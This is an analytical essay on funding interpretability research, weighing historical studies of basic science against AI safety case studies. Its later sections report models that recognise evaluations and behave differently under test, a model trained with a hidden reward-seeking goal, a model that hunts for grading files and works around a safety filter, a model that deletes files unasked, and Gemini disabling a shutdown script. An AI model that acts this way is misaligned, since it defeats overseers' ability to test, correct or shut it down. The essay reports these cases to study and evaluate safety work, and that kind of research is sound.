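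FAS's last recommendation is that agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work. Agencies would need to rank systems by how well people understand them, which FAS concedes is difficult today. Introducing the preference too early could reward suppliers for convincing-looking explanations. A safer first step would be to require access to activations, which would let agencies use better tools as researchers develop them.

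The FAS proposal relies on Amodei's estimate that interpretability will take 5 to 10 years and on a forecast that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027. If both are right, money that has to pass through a national plan and an annual budget will come too late for the first such systems, though it could still help with later ones.

### The calls compared

The totals below overlap because Schmidt Sciences and ARIA both support the Alignment Project. A dash means the funder's main announcement gives no figure.

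| Call | Total | Each grant | Length | What applicants must offer | Goal it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety, 2025 | About $40 million planned | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Usually 6 months to 2 years | A project in one of 21 areas, preferably a favourite | Both, with a preference for assurance |
| Schmidt Sciences, interpretability pilot, 2026 | – | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Tools that beat methods without access to weights | Assurance, through monitors and steering |
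| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | – | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years | Concrete experiments, and lessons even from failure | Understanding, with assurance as the motive |
| ARIA, machine learning for Safeguarded AI, cancelled in 2025 | £18 million | One award | – | AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees | Formal assurance |
| ARIA, cybersecurity, 2026 | Part of a £59 million programme | – | 8-week sprints | Software with machine-checked proofs, open to attack by a red team | Formal assurance |
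| UK AISI, Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | – | A relevant, feasible and original project that others can act on | Both |
| UK AISI, Challenge Fund, 2025 | – | £50,000 to £200,000 | – | Security or safety research that would not otherwise happen | Mostly assurance |

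## Reading the historical record on basic research

Funders who pay for understanding usually can't say beforehand what it will be good for. In *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critic of Google DeepMind's change of direction calls ambitious interpretability a "slow burn bet" whose benefits nobody can specify in advance, and admits that such a bet is hard to sell when timelines are short. Richard Ngo, who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, went further in his comment about Newton and Darwin under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that for the most important breakthroughs it is "nearly impossible to identify a theory of change", meaning an account of how the work will lead to a benefit. If Ngo is right, a funder who demands such an account from every applicant will reject some of the best ones.

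In the discussion that followed, Ngo said he wanted more science and less engineering. He named mechanistic interpretability as one of roughly two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him, and thought engineering work reduces risk only if people get lucky. His main opponent pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people would call science. The historical studies have the same problem of definition.

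Google DeepMind's team answered a similar objection in an appendix to the post, that basic science has heavier tails, so a few enormous successes account for most of its value. The team thinks this might be true, but a researcher who accepts it still doesn't know what to work on, because it is hard to tell which ideas are the great ones. The team therefore suggests that researchers stop after about two weeks and decide deliberately whether to continue. It expects that the next researcher to join the field should still do pragmatic work.

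Both sides could be right, because a heavy-tailed distribution of returns doesn't determine how often projects succeed. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 1,000 produces a benefit worth 10,000 units and the rest produce nothing. The average is 10 units per project, which is more than a dependable applied project worth 5. If the success rate is one in 5,000, the average falls to 2, which is less than the applied project. A funder can't use Newton and Darwin to tell which case applies, since people remember them because they succeeded.

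### What Project Hindsight counted

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to find out what its research money had bought. For *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists examined 20 military systems, among them the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a cargo plane and a night-vision scope. They listed the science and technology in each system that its predecessor had lacked, then traced each item back to "events", each defined as a new idea together with the work that examined or tested it. Each team had about three months, and together they documented 710 events, nearly all from after the Second World War.

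Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91 per cent of the events as technology and 9 per cent as science. Most of the science had a military or commercial purpose, and only 0.3 per cent of all events, or about two of them, came from research with no purpose beyond knowledge. According to the final report, 61 per cent of the events aimed to meet the requirements of a particular system. The armed forces had paid directly for about 85 per cent of the new knowledge, although they had provided only a little over 60 per cent of the country's spending in these areas.

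Some of the project's less famous findings are more useful to a research funder. The science that contributed to the most weapon systems was in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of it was not tied to a particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. This is close to the use-inspired research in Stokes's grid. In a sample of important contributions made outside the group of recognised experts, the researchers had disagreed with their peers about which approach to take, left the group and found money elsewhere. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that every field needs more than one source of funds.

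The record also shows that planners badly misjudged whether the science was finished. Development of the LANCE missile began after assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available, yet about 41 per cent of the events that contributed to it happened after development started. For Minuteman II the figure was 60 per cent. The engineers had extrapolated from experience, and the more advanced the system, the further they had to extrapolate. A laboratory that thinks it knows enough about networks to build reliable safeguards could be making the same mistake.

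The project failed to calculate a return on research spending, which was one of its goals. A modern weapon combined 100 or more advances, few of which would have been worth much alone, and over 80 per cent of the events were used in more than one system. As a result, nobody could say how much of a missile's improvement to credit to any single piece of research.

The results embarrassed defenders of basic science. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, officials at the National Science Foundation and elsewhere objected to an early draft, which had called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. The published version said instead that science had contributed most when researchers directed it towards a need. The final report cautions against judging the value of the whole stock of scientific knowledge from these results, since the teams had counted only additions to it.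 It also suggests that undirected research is useful largely through education. About 92 per cent of the contributors on whom the project had information held degrees in science or engineering, and they relied constantly on old results such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations.

### Why TRACES found the opposite

The National Science Foundation, which mostly pays for basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* traced five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas. It sorted the key events into research without a mission, research with a mission, and development.

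About 70 per cent of the events were research without a mission. This work peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 90 per cent of it was complete ten years before. Ferrites, the magnetic ceramics that early computers used for memory, are typical. Their history begins with crystal chemistry in 1895, passes through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, and peaks in the 1930s. Computers gave ferrites their first commercial use in the early 1950s. A crystallographer seeking funding in 1895 could not have cited computer memory as a reason for the work, so this example supports Ngo's argument.

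The two studies disagree mainly because they covered different periods. Hindsight went back only to 1945, while TRACES went back to the 1850s. If undirected research tends to come 20 to 30 years before an innovation, a search that covers 20 years will miss most of it. Hindsight also compared each weapon with its predecessor, so it did not count any science that both versions used. Sherwin and Isenson defended this choice on practical grounds. They suggested that investigators could repeat the method in steps to reach earlier contributions, but that comparing a military radio from 1966 with one from 1916 would be much harder because almost every part had changed.

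Definitions also mattered. The Hindsight teams generally defined an event as something that led to an engineering application, which tends to leave out pure science. The TRACES researchers counted research as having no mission if the scientist wasn't aiming at a specific application, so the category could include work with a fairly practical purpose.

These choices can greatly change the share of events credited to undirected science, even when the history is the same. Suppose an innovation depends on 100 events, of which 70 are undirected science and 30 are applied. All the applied events happened in the past 20 years, but only 20 of the undirected ones did. Undirected science's share of the full history is 70 per cent. If only the past 20 years count, its share falls to 20 events out of 50, or 40 per cent. If the definition also excludes half of those 20 because they led to no engineering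 test, the share falls to 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent.

The two studies' findings are therefore more compatible than their headline conclusions suggest. In both, most of the work done in the final years before a product appeared was applied research, and the undirected science it relied on was usually old. Hindsight can guide a funder who wants a better version of an existing device within ten years, while TRACES is more relevant to whether the device could have existed without that science.

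A funder cannot learn from either study what a typical project returns, because both sets of researchers began with successes. Suppose 70 of an innovation's 100 key events came from 7,000 undirected projects and 30 came from 1,000 applied ones. Undirected research then produced most of the key events, but an applied project was three times as likely to produce one. The 70 per cent reported in TRACES could therefore be accurate and still mislead a funder about what to fund next. A similar bias affects Hindsight's finding about needs. David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg complained in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979) that studies of this kind define a need so loosely that almost any successful innovation can be said to have met one.

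### Clinical advances and an attempt to repeat the result

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps applied the method to medicine in *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976). They asked physicians to name the ten most important clinical advances in treating the heart and lungs over the previous 30 years. The choices included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With the help of about 140 consultants, Comroe and Dripps selected 529 articles that had been essential to those advances.

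Comroe and Dripps found that 41 per cent of the key articles reported work with no clinical aim. Their test for this was strict, because an article counted as clinical if its author even briefly mentioned an interest in diagnosing, treating or explaining a disease. They classed 62 per cent of the articles as basic research, a higher figure because they counted any search for mechanisms as basic, whatever the motive. By that definition, much mechanistic interpretability is basic research, even when a company does it to fix a product.

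The method depended heavily on what the experts chose to include. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason re-examined the study in *Basic Research and Health* (2003) and concluded that its findings were neither repeatable nor reliable. When they traced citations back from advances in intensive care for newborn babies, they could classify only 2 to 21 per cent of the underlying research as basic. Part of the difference from the original study may reflect the different branch of medicine. But the wide range within their own results shows that the share of basic research depends partly on the rules for counting it.

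| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share of research with no practical aim, or classed as basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | Mostly to 1945 | 0.3 per cent undirected science |
| TRACES | Five innovations | To the 1850s | About 70 per cent without a mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | Ten clinical advances | No fixed limit | 41 per cent without a clinical aim |
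| Grant and colleagues | Advances in newborn care | As far as the citations they followed | 2 to 21 per cent basic |

### Following the money forwards

Later researchers avoided the bias towards successes by starting from the grants, including those that led nowhere. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat looked for links between patents and about 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. Roughly 10 per cent of the grants produced a patent directly, and about 30 per cent produced an article that a patent later cited.

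Judging the programme by the researchers' own patents would therefore have missed most of its connections to industry. Li and colleagues also found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether a patent cited the resulting work. Favouring either grants with an obvious application or basic science for its own sake would not have given funders more research that companies drew on.

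A citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat, 2019) uses a quirk of the NIH's rules to estimate the effect of additional money. Panels of specialists in a scientific field score the applications, but the money comes from institutes that each cover a group of diseases. Each institute funds applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. A research area can therefore get more money in one year than another because several of its applications fell just above the cutoff. The paper compares luckier areas with less lucky ones and estimates that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by companies.

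About half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was supposed to address. That is good evidence for a moderate version of Ngo's claim. The NIH could reasonably expect the money to lead to patents, but it couldn't predict which diseases they would address. An interpretability funder in the same position should be wary of scoring a project only against the safety problem named in its proposal.

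*The Dual Frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, measures how far science is from practical use by tracing citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. An article that a patent cites is one step away, an article cited by that one is two steps away, and so on. Of the articles cited at least once, 80 per cent connect to a later patent, usually in two to four steps. Mathematics is among the fields most distant from patents, while parts of computer science are close to them.

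A chain of several citations linking a patent to an article is weak evidence that the article influenced the invention, because researchers often cite work they barely used. Ahmadpoor and Jones's more interesting finding for this debate is that articles cited directly by patents are also unusually influential within science. If great discoveries typically came from people who worked far from any application, one would expect the reverse. Some of the pattern could arise because inventors are more likely to hear of celebrated articles. But the result gives funders no reason to treat closeness to an application as a sign of shallow science.

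None of this work tests Ngo's claim about the greatest breakthroughs. A discovery on the scale of Darwin's is too rare to show up in an average over patents, and much of its value is unrelated to patents. For lesser discoveries, the statistical studies suggest that a funder can expect some return on basic research without a detailed account of how it will come about.

### How long the payoff takes

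The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering found that basic research on an assigned problem was used in a weapon about nine years after the idea. Some results of undirected research took 20 years or more. In medicine, people often quote an average of 17 years between research and its use in treating patients.

In *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (2011), Zoë Slote Morris, Steven Wooding and Jonathan Grant reviewed 23 papers on the lag between medical research and its use, and found that the researchers had measured different things. One might measure from the award of a grant and another from publication, and some measured to the release of a clinical guideline while others measured to wide adoption by doctors. Several estimates nevertheless came out near 17 years, which makes the average look more reliable than it is. The average also hides large differences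 between treatments.

A funder with a deadline needs to know the spread of times that research takes to produce useful results more than the average. If half of all useful results take 8 years and the other half take 26, the average is 17 years, but half would still arrive within a ten-year deadline.

### Long grants and tolerance of failure

The length and conditions of a grant can affect what researchers attempt. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding American biology research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, funds chosen scientists for five years at a time and usually renews their funding at least once. It lets them change direction, tolerates early failure, and gives anyone it drops two years of reduced funding. A standard NIH grant is typically shorter, pays for a defined project and is hard to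 renew if the project fails.

The economists compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but relied on NIH grants. They weighted the second group so that its record before the appointments resembled that of the first. The HHMI investigators published about 39 per cent more than expected, and nearly twice as many articles in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more articles that did worse than their own earlier work. This pattern would be expected if the terms encouraged risk-taking, and it fits Manso's theoretical argument that the best way to motivate exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

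HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so its committees may have spotted promise that the statistics didn't capture. Its investigators also gained prestige and money, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the effect of patient funding. Because the investigators all had excellent records already, the results are a reason to give proven interpretability researchers five years of funding, but they don't show that a foundation should offer the same terms to every applicant.

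Google DeepMind's team advises researchers to stop and think after two weeks. This need not conflict with HHMI's tolerance, which concerns when a funder withdraws support rather than when a researcher reconsiders an approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it is happy for someone to attack one difficult problem with a series of approaches, each for two weeks. A scientist with a five-year grant could work this way, but quarterly payments tied to milestones promised in the original proposal would make it much harder.

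### Why companies pay for too little knowledge

Even if basic research is worth what it costs, the organisation that pays may not get the benefit. Richard Nelson set out this argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), and Kenneth Arrow developed it in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose research costs *C*, is worth *V* to everyone together, and lets the company that pays for it capture a share *s* of that value. Society gains from the research whenever *V* is greater than *C*, but the company profits only if *sV* is greater than *C*. It will therefore turn down every project for which

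*C* < *V* < *C*/*s*

If a method for finding hidden goals cost $10 million to develop and was worth $50 million to the AI industry, a developer that captured a tenth of that value would lose $5 million.

A company could try to raise *s* by keeping the result secret or charging for it. Arrow explained that this is unsatisfactory because knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists, so any restriction prevents some people from using it for no good reason. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge a discovery until they know what it is, and by then they no longer need to pay. Arrow added that companies avoid risky research because they can't insure against its failure. He concluded that governments or other bodies that don't have to make a profit should pay for much of it.

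Nelson expected companies with many different products to do better than the rest, because the results of basic research are often useful outside the field where the work began, and such companies have a better chance of using them. The largest AI laboratories fit this description, since a discovery about how networks represent concepts might help with almost anything they sell. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that part of the reason companies do research is to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. The laboratories' published interpretability research is therefore consistent with the theory, which predicts that companies will do less research than would be worthwhile, rather than none.

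The argument gives foundations and governments a reason to pay for the most widely usable knowledge, such as open methods, replications and careful reports of failure. A laboratory gets most of the benefit from debugging its own model, so it has less need of a subsidy for that work. If public money pays for research inside a company, the funder should insist on publication, because the grant was justified by other people being able to use the results.

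A developer may also spend too little on showing that its AI system is safe, because it bears only part of the harm if the system causes a disaster. A government could address this without a grant, which is not the obvious remedy, by requiring evidence of safety before release or making the developer liable for more of the damage. The company would then pay for the assurance itself, but no comparable rule can oblige it to discover how networks work in general.

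Nelson and Arrow assumed that knowledge that spills over to others does good. A commenter replying to Ngo questioned that assumption for AI, asking whether open-ended curiosity had also driven AI progress and "got humanity into its current mess". Ngo answered that researchers in the field's early decades had been trying to understand cognition, and that the rise of deep learning put that effort on hold in favour of measurable results. Still, interpretability can speed up AI development. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which interpretability led to better models, as evidence of its value. A funder whose only aim is safety should subtract some of that value, or at least not count it twice.

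### Carrying the evidence over to interpretability

The delays in the historical record are too long for anyone who expects dangerous systems soon. Research that began in December 2026 and took 17 years would reach its users in 2043. Google DeepMind's team gives extra weight to AGI arriving by 2030. Even with a delay of nine years, which was typical for directed research in Hindsight, the results would arrive in 2035, five years after that date.

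Interpretability may move faster, though. Part of the delay in medicine comes from clinical trials, regulators and the slow spread of new habits among doctors, and a new weapon needed factories. A laboratory can test a probe in days and add it to a monitoring system with a software change. Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that parts of computer science lie close to the boundary with patents also suggests a shorter path. These are reasons to expect a lag of less than 17 years, but not one as short as two. In the cases TRACES studied, the slow part was the decades in which scientists built up the ideas, and better software distribution doesn't shorten that. AI systems that do research might, but we can't estimate by how much from historical studies.

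AI models also change much faster than the human body does. A discovery about the human heart in 1930 was still true of patients in 1970, but an account of how one model handles a task may be obsolete when its developer replaces the model a few months later. Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that much of what mechanistic interpretability researchers learn doesn't transfer well, and concludes that when the model under study is far from the systems that matter, the lasting contribution is usually the method rather than the insight. The team found that a model represents whether it recognises a person or place, and learned something from this about why models make up facts. But it values the work more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal things nobody was looking for.

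An applicant seeking funding for scientific understanding could say which part of the result they expect to hold for the next two generations of models, and plan to test it on a model released after the project began. This requires less than a theory of change, so researchers could do it without knowing how their work will be used. It would still exclude a good deal of work on the peculiarities of a single network.

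The Hindsight report's point about education applies to interpretability better than anything else in the historical record. A doctoral student can learn to design careful experiments on a model that nobody uses any more, and take that skill to a safety team within a few years. The benefit doesn't depend on whether the original findings last. A funder can also count it fairly easily by asking where former students and staff work now.

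The largest gap is that there is no count of failures. Interpretability has many published successes but no equivalent of the NIH's records, which let economists see how many grants led to nothing they could detect. Patents would be a poor measure because a laboratory that uses a published method to check its model seldom files one. A foundation could start by keeping a public list of every interpretability project it funds and adding, some years later, who used the result and for what.

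Britain's Alignment Project could learn from the applications it nearly funded. It turned down 41 of the proposals on its shortlist. Some of those teams will have found money elsewhere, and others will have given up. If the project compared them in 2029 with the teams it funded, it could begin to estimate what its grants had added, as Azoulay and colleagues did for the NIH. The estimate would be very rough with so few projects, and funders would need to combine several rounds before relying on it.

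## Estimating what understanding has returned within interpretability

Without a record of failed projects, nobody can calculate the average return on basic research in interpretability. A funder can instead take one use at a time and work out how much it owed to earlier understanding, by asking five questions:

1. Who used the result, and for what?
2. Which earlier results did that use depend on?
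3. Did the researchers behind those results have this use in mind?
4. Would a simpler method have worked?
5. Would someone else have produced the results in time?

Which goal gets the credit depends on what the researchers intended, but the amount does not. If they wanted general knowledge, the use is a return on the understanding goal. The credit is smaller if a simpler method could have achieved some of the benefit, or if another group might have done the same work. Suppose a new audit method prevents harm worth 100 units, but prompting alone would have prevented 60 of them, so the method added 40. If there was also a 75 per cent chance that another group would have published the method in time, the grant that funded it deserves credit for about 10 units. A funder will rarely have such exact figures, but rough ones are enough to question an applicant who claims all 100.

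### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic wanted to know how far to trust the model's good results on tests of misbehaviour. One test consists of 100 invented situations, called honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself just before a compliance scan. According to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model misbehaved in none of them, while the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of its answers that the situation looked like a test.

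The researchers tried to suppress this recognition with 14 steering vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one pair, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of a sentence describing the Assistant as undergoing testing, and subtracted the activations for a similar sentence in which it was having a conversation with a user:

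*v* = *h*(testing) − *h*(conversation)

They then ran the honeypots while subtracting a multiple of this vector at every position in the text:

*h*′ = *h* − *cv*

They set the strength *c* by trial and error, because a weak push has no visible effect and a strong one produces nonsense.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the honeypots, but most gave a rate between 1 and 5 per cent, or zero. The roughly 8 per cent reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is therefore the top of the range. The highest of 14 noisy results tends to overestimate the true rate, and eight or nine cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 16 per cent.

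Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other tests, with weaker effects.

| Test | Sonnet 4 misbehaved | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved | Sonnet 4.5 with steering | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | About 11% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | Over 80% |
| Sabotage of research | Over 40% | 0% | A few per cent at most | 100% |
| Financial crimes | – | 0% | 0% | 10% |

On the sabotage test, steering brought back only a small part of the misbehaviour seen in Sonnet 4, even though Sonnet 4.5 had recognised every scenario as a test. Anthropic concluded that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests and partly because its behaviour really has improved. Google DeepMind's team goes further than this evidence allows when it writes that the tests measured awareness of evaluation and not alignment.

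#### Where the vectors came from

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) traces steering vectors to 2022, when Subramani and colleagues extracted them from language models to control the text the models generate. In 2023 Turner and colleagues built vectors by comparing activations on contrasting inputs. Anthropic made its four vectors this way, using pairs of prompts. Also in 2023, Li and colleagues found directions related to truthfulness, and Zou and colleagues proposed reading and changing such directions as a general way to monitor and control models. Rimsky and colleagues developed the contrasting-pairs method further in 2024.

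None of this work could have been aimed at Sonnet 4.5's problem, because models hardly ever changed their behaviour in response to tests before 2025. But much of it was aimed at controlling what models write, so the goal of understanding deserves only part of the credit. Earlier research made a more basic contribution. Barez and colleagues describe how Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that a network can learn to represent a concept across many units at once, which makes it reasonable to look for a direction instead of a neuron. They also trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding, including Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 research on how the brain might represent natural images.

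Several groups published related methods within about two years, so any one grant probably brought the technique forward by months. Cancelling all the grants might have delayed it much longer. A funder deciding on a single project should use the smaller estimate, and one deciding whether to support the whole area should use the larger.

#### Whether a simpler method would have worked

Anthropic could tell without interpretability that the test scores were suspect, because the model kept writing that it suspected a test. Steering provided an estimate of how much this suspicion affected the scores, and some evidence of suspicion that the model did not mention. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and wrote nothing about a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed the testing vector.

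The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model that it isn't being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares the two approaches on a model that produces a particular marker when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Stating that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, and no steering vector worked as well. Stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. Such statements might not have convinced Sonnet 4.5, since a model that suspects a trick may treat the denial as part of it.

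Researchers can also directly measure whether a model behaves better when they tell it, truthfully, that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one coding honeypot, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the cheating rate of Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and needed no access to activations, though peralice calls it very tentative.

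A third option is to make tests more realistic. UK AISI ran real deployment tasks through its testing software, and models couldn't reliably tell them from the original deployment data, though they did recognise some of the scenarios AISI had generated to test safety. AISI found no sabotage of research by Sonnet 4.5 or two other Claude models. Google DeepMind's team doubts that realism can keep up with models' ability to recognise tests, because models can detect text written by other models, which rules out most cheap ways of producing tests. In December 2025, the team could not think of a method it expected to beat steering on this problem, but later results on prompts are a reason to test that claim on each new model.

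#### Whether the vector itself caused the misbehaviour

The experiment is only informative if the vectors removed recognition of tests and nothing else. If a vector mixed "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would cause misbehaviour even in a model that would never misbehave in real use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind's team both consider this unlikely, although Anthropic says it can't definitively rule it out. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. When the model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the decision, which is unusual when misbehaviour occurs naturally.

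Anthropic offers three pieces of evidence against these explanations. The contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour. Ten random features from the autoencoder, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, caused no misbehaviour. The third comes from 1,000 unsteered answers by an earlier version of the model. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features for fakery and fiction were slightly better than chance at separating good behaviour from bad. Anthropic stresses that this relationship is weak.

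The comparison with random features is less conclusive than it looks. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector, so beating it shows only that the vector does more than an unrelated one. Luo and colleagues also explain that vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts. They studied a vector meant to make the open model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, and adjusted every direction until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The vector beat all 320 random directions. They then built 320 more from the vector's own training pairs, choosing at random which member of each pair to subtract from the other. Four of these did better than the real vector, which was enough for it to fail the strict threshold they had set in advance. The failure shows how hard specificity is to establish, but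 it doesn't show that the vector's effect came from something other than the intended concept, because all four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector.

Two other papers make the worry more concrete. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes vectors, derived from training on a narrow task, that caused bad behaviour in unrelated areas. This shows that steering can have such effects, but the vectors came from a different procedure, so it doesn't show that steering had them in Sonnet 4.5. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering an open model with features labelled as sycophancy made it about as aware of evaluation as steering with features labelled as scheming. A label can therefore be a poor guide to what a vector changes.

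The Sonnet 4.5 case is good evidence that research on internal representations can help in a safety assessment. It gave the researchers a warning that a score of zero was too favourable, but it did not measure how often the model misbehaves in real use. That rate could be above or below 8 per cent.

### The hidden-goal audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training, even if it had to exploit the graders' flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

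The comparison seems to favour looking inside the model, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. An outside auditor without the training data could not repeat them. The sparse autoencoders that teams used deserve some credit, since earlier researchers had developed them as a general way to read activations. To measure how much, Marks and colleagues would have needed a team with the data but not the weights, and another with the weights but not the data.

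*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, makes more of these comparisons. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, and did not use the target's internals.

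White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and had received the weaker training against confessing, five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. One steering vector, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent sometimes ignored or misread good evidence from a tool, so some of the shortfall may be due to the agent, and a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

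The results also depend on what researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that three white-box tools helped an auditor recover a planted racial bias, but that steering made it harder to recover a bias about age. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether any measured benefit would carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The hidden-goal audit therefore supports only the claim that auditors with full access can find at least one kind of planted goal. It doesn't show that they needed interpretability to do so.

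### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

By 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in several parts of a single safety assessment. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored features for concepts such as deception and cheating during training. Its software flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a reference set, grouped them and discarded uninteresting cases, such as fiction about deception. Staff then read the most worrying groups. In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer for files describing how its work would be graded. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way.

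This use has a clear beneficiary and led to action, but the searches and commands in the published examples also appear in the transcripts, so a language model reading the text might have caught them. The features deserve credit only for the episodes that such a model would miss.

Another finding would have been harder to reach by reading transcripts. Anthropic wanted to know why an earlier version of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Steering it towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made these actions more likely, while steering it towards frustration or paranoia made them less likely, apparently because negative emotions led the model to deliberate more before acting. Positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions in unsteered transcripts. Anthropic had published its general research on emotion vectors only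 recently, so that research became useful quickly. Nobody had an obvious reason to try a prompt that would make the model more anxious, which strengthens the case for crediting the earlier research.

Anthropic also repeated the Sonnet 4.5 experiment with better controls. It built the control vectors from pairs of sentences too, but used harmless ones, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Suppressing recognition of tests made an early version of the model more willing to cooperate with misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than the unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. The new controls provide stronger evidence than the random features used for Sonnet 4.5, but the result still concerns a version that Anthropic later changed.

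The tools sometimes gave conflicting results. Anthropic's probe for whether the model recognised it was being tested was noisy and only weakly correlated with the output of its activation verbaliser. The verbaliser is a model trained to describe activations in words, and it sometimes invents details. In another episode, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model tried to work around the filter. Features for policy violations and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser described the model as treating its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as meaning that the model registered that it was evading a check but did not regard this as wrong. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relies on interpretability to conclude that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. A funder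 should ask which tools support that conclusion and whether their results are consistent.

Later reporting has not settled how much it matters that models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's white-box analysis found signs that recognising a test shaped a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour, which anyone judging the model's safety needs more than the percentage.

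### The shutdown study

Google DeepMind's shutdown study is a useful contrast, because the model stopped resisting shutdown once the team had read its reasoning and clarified its instructions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a set-up in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. The instructions warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem, before it had finished them all. The model could find and disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

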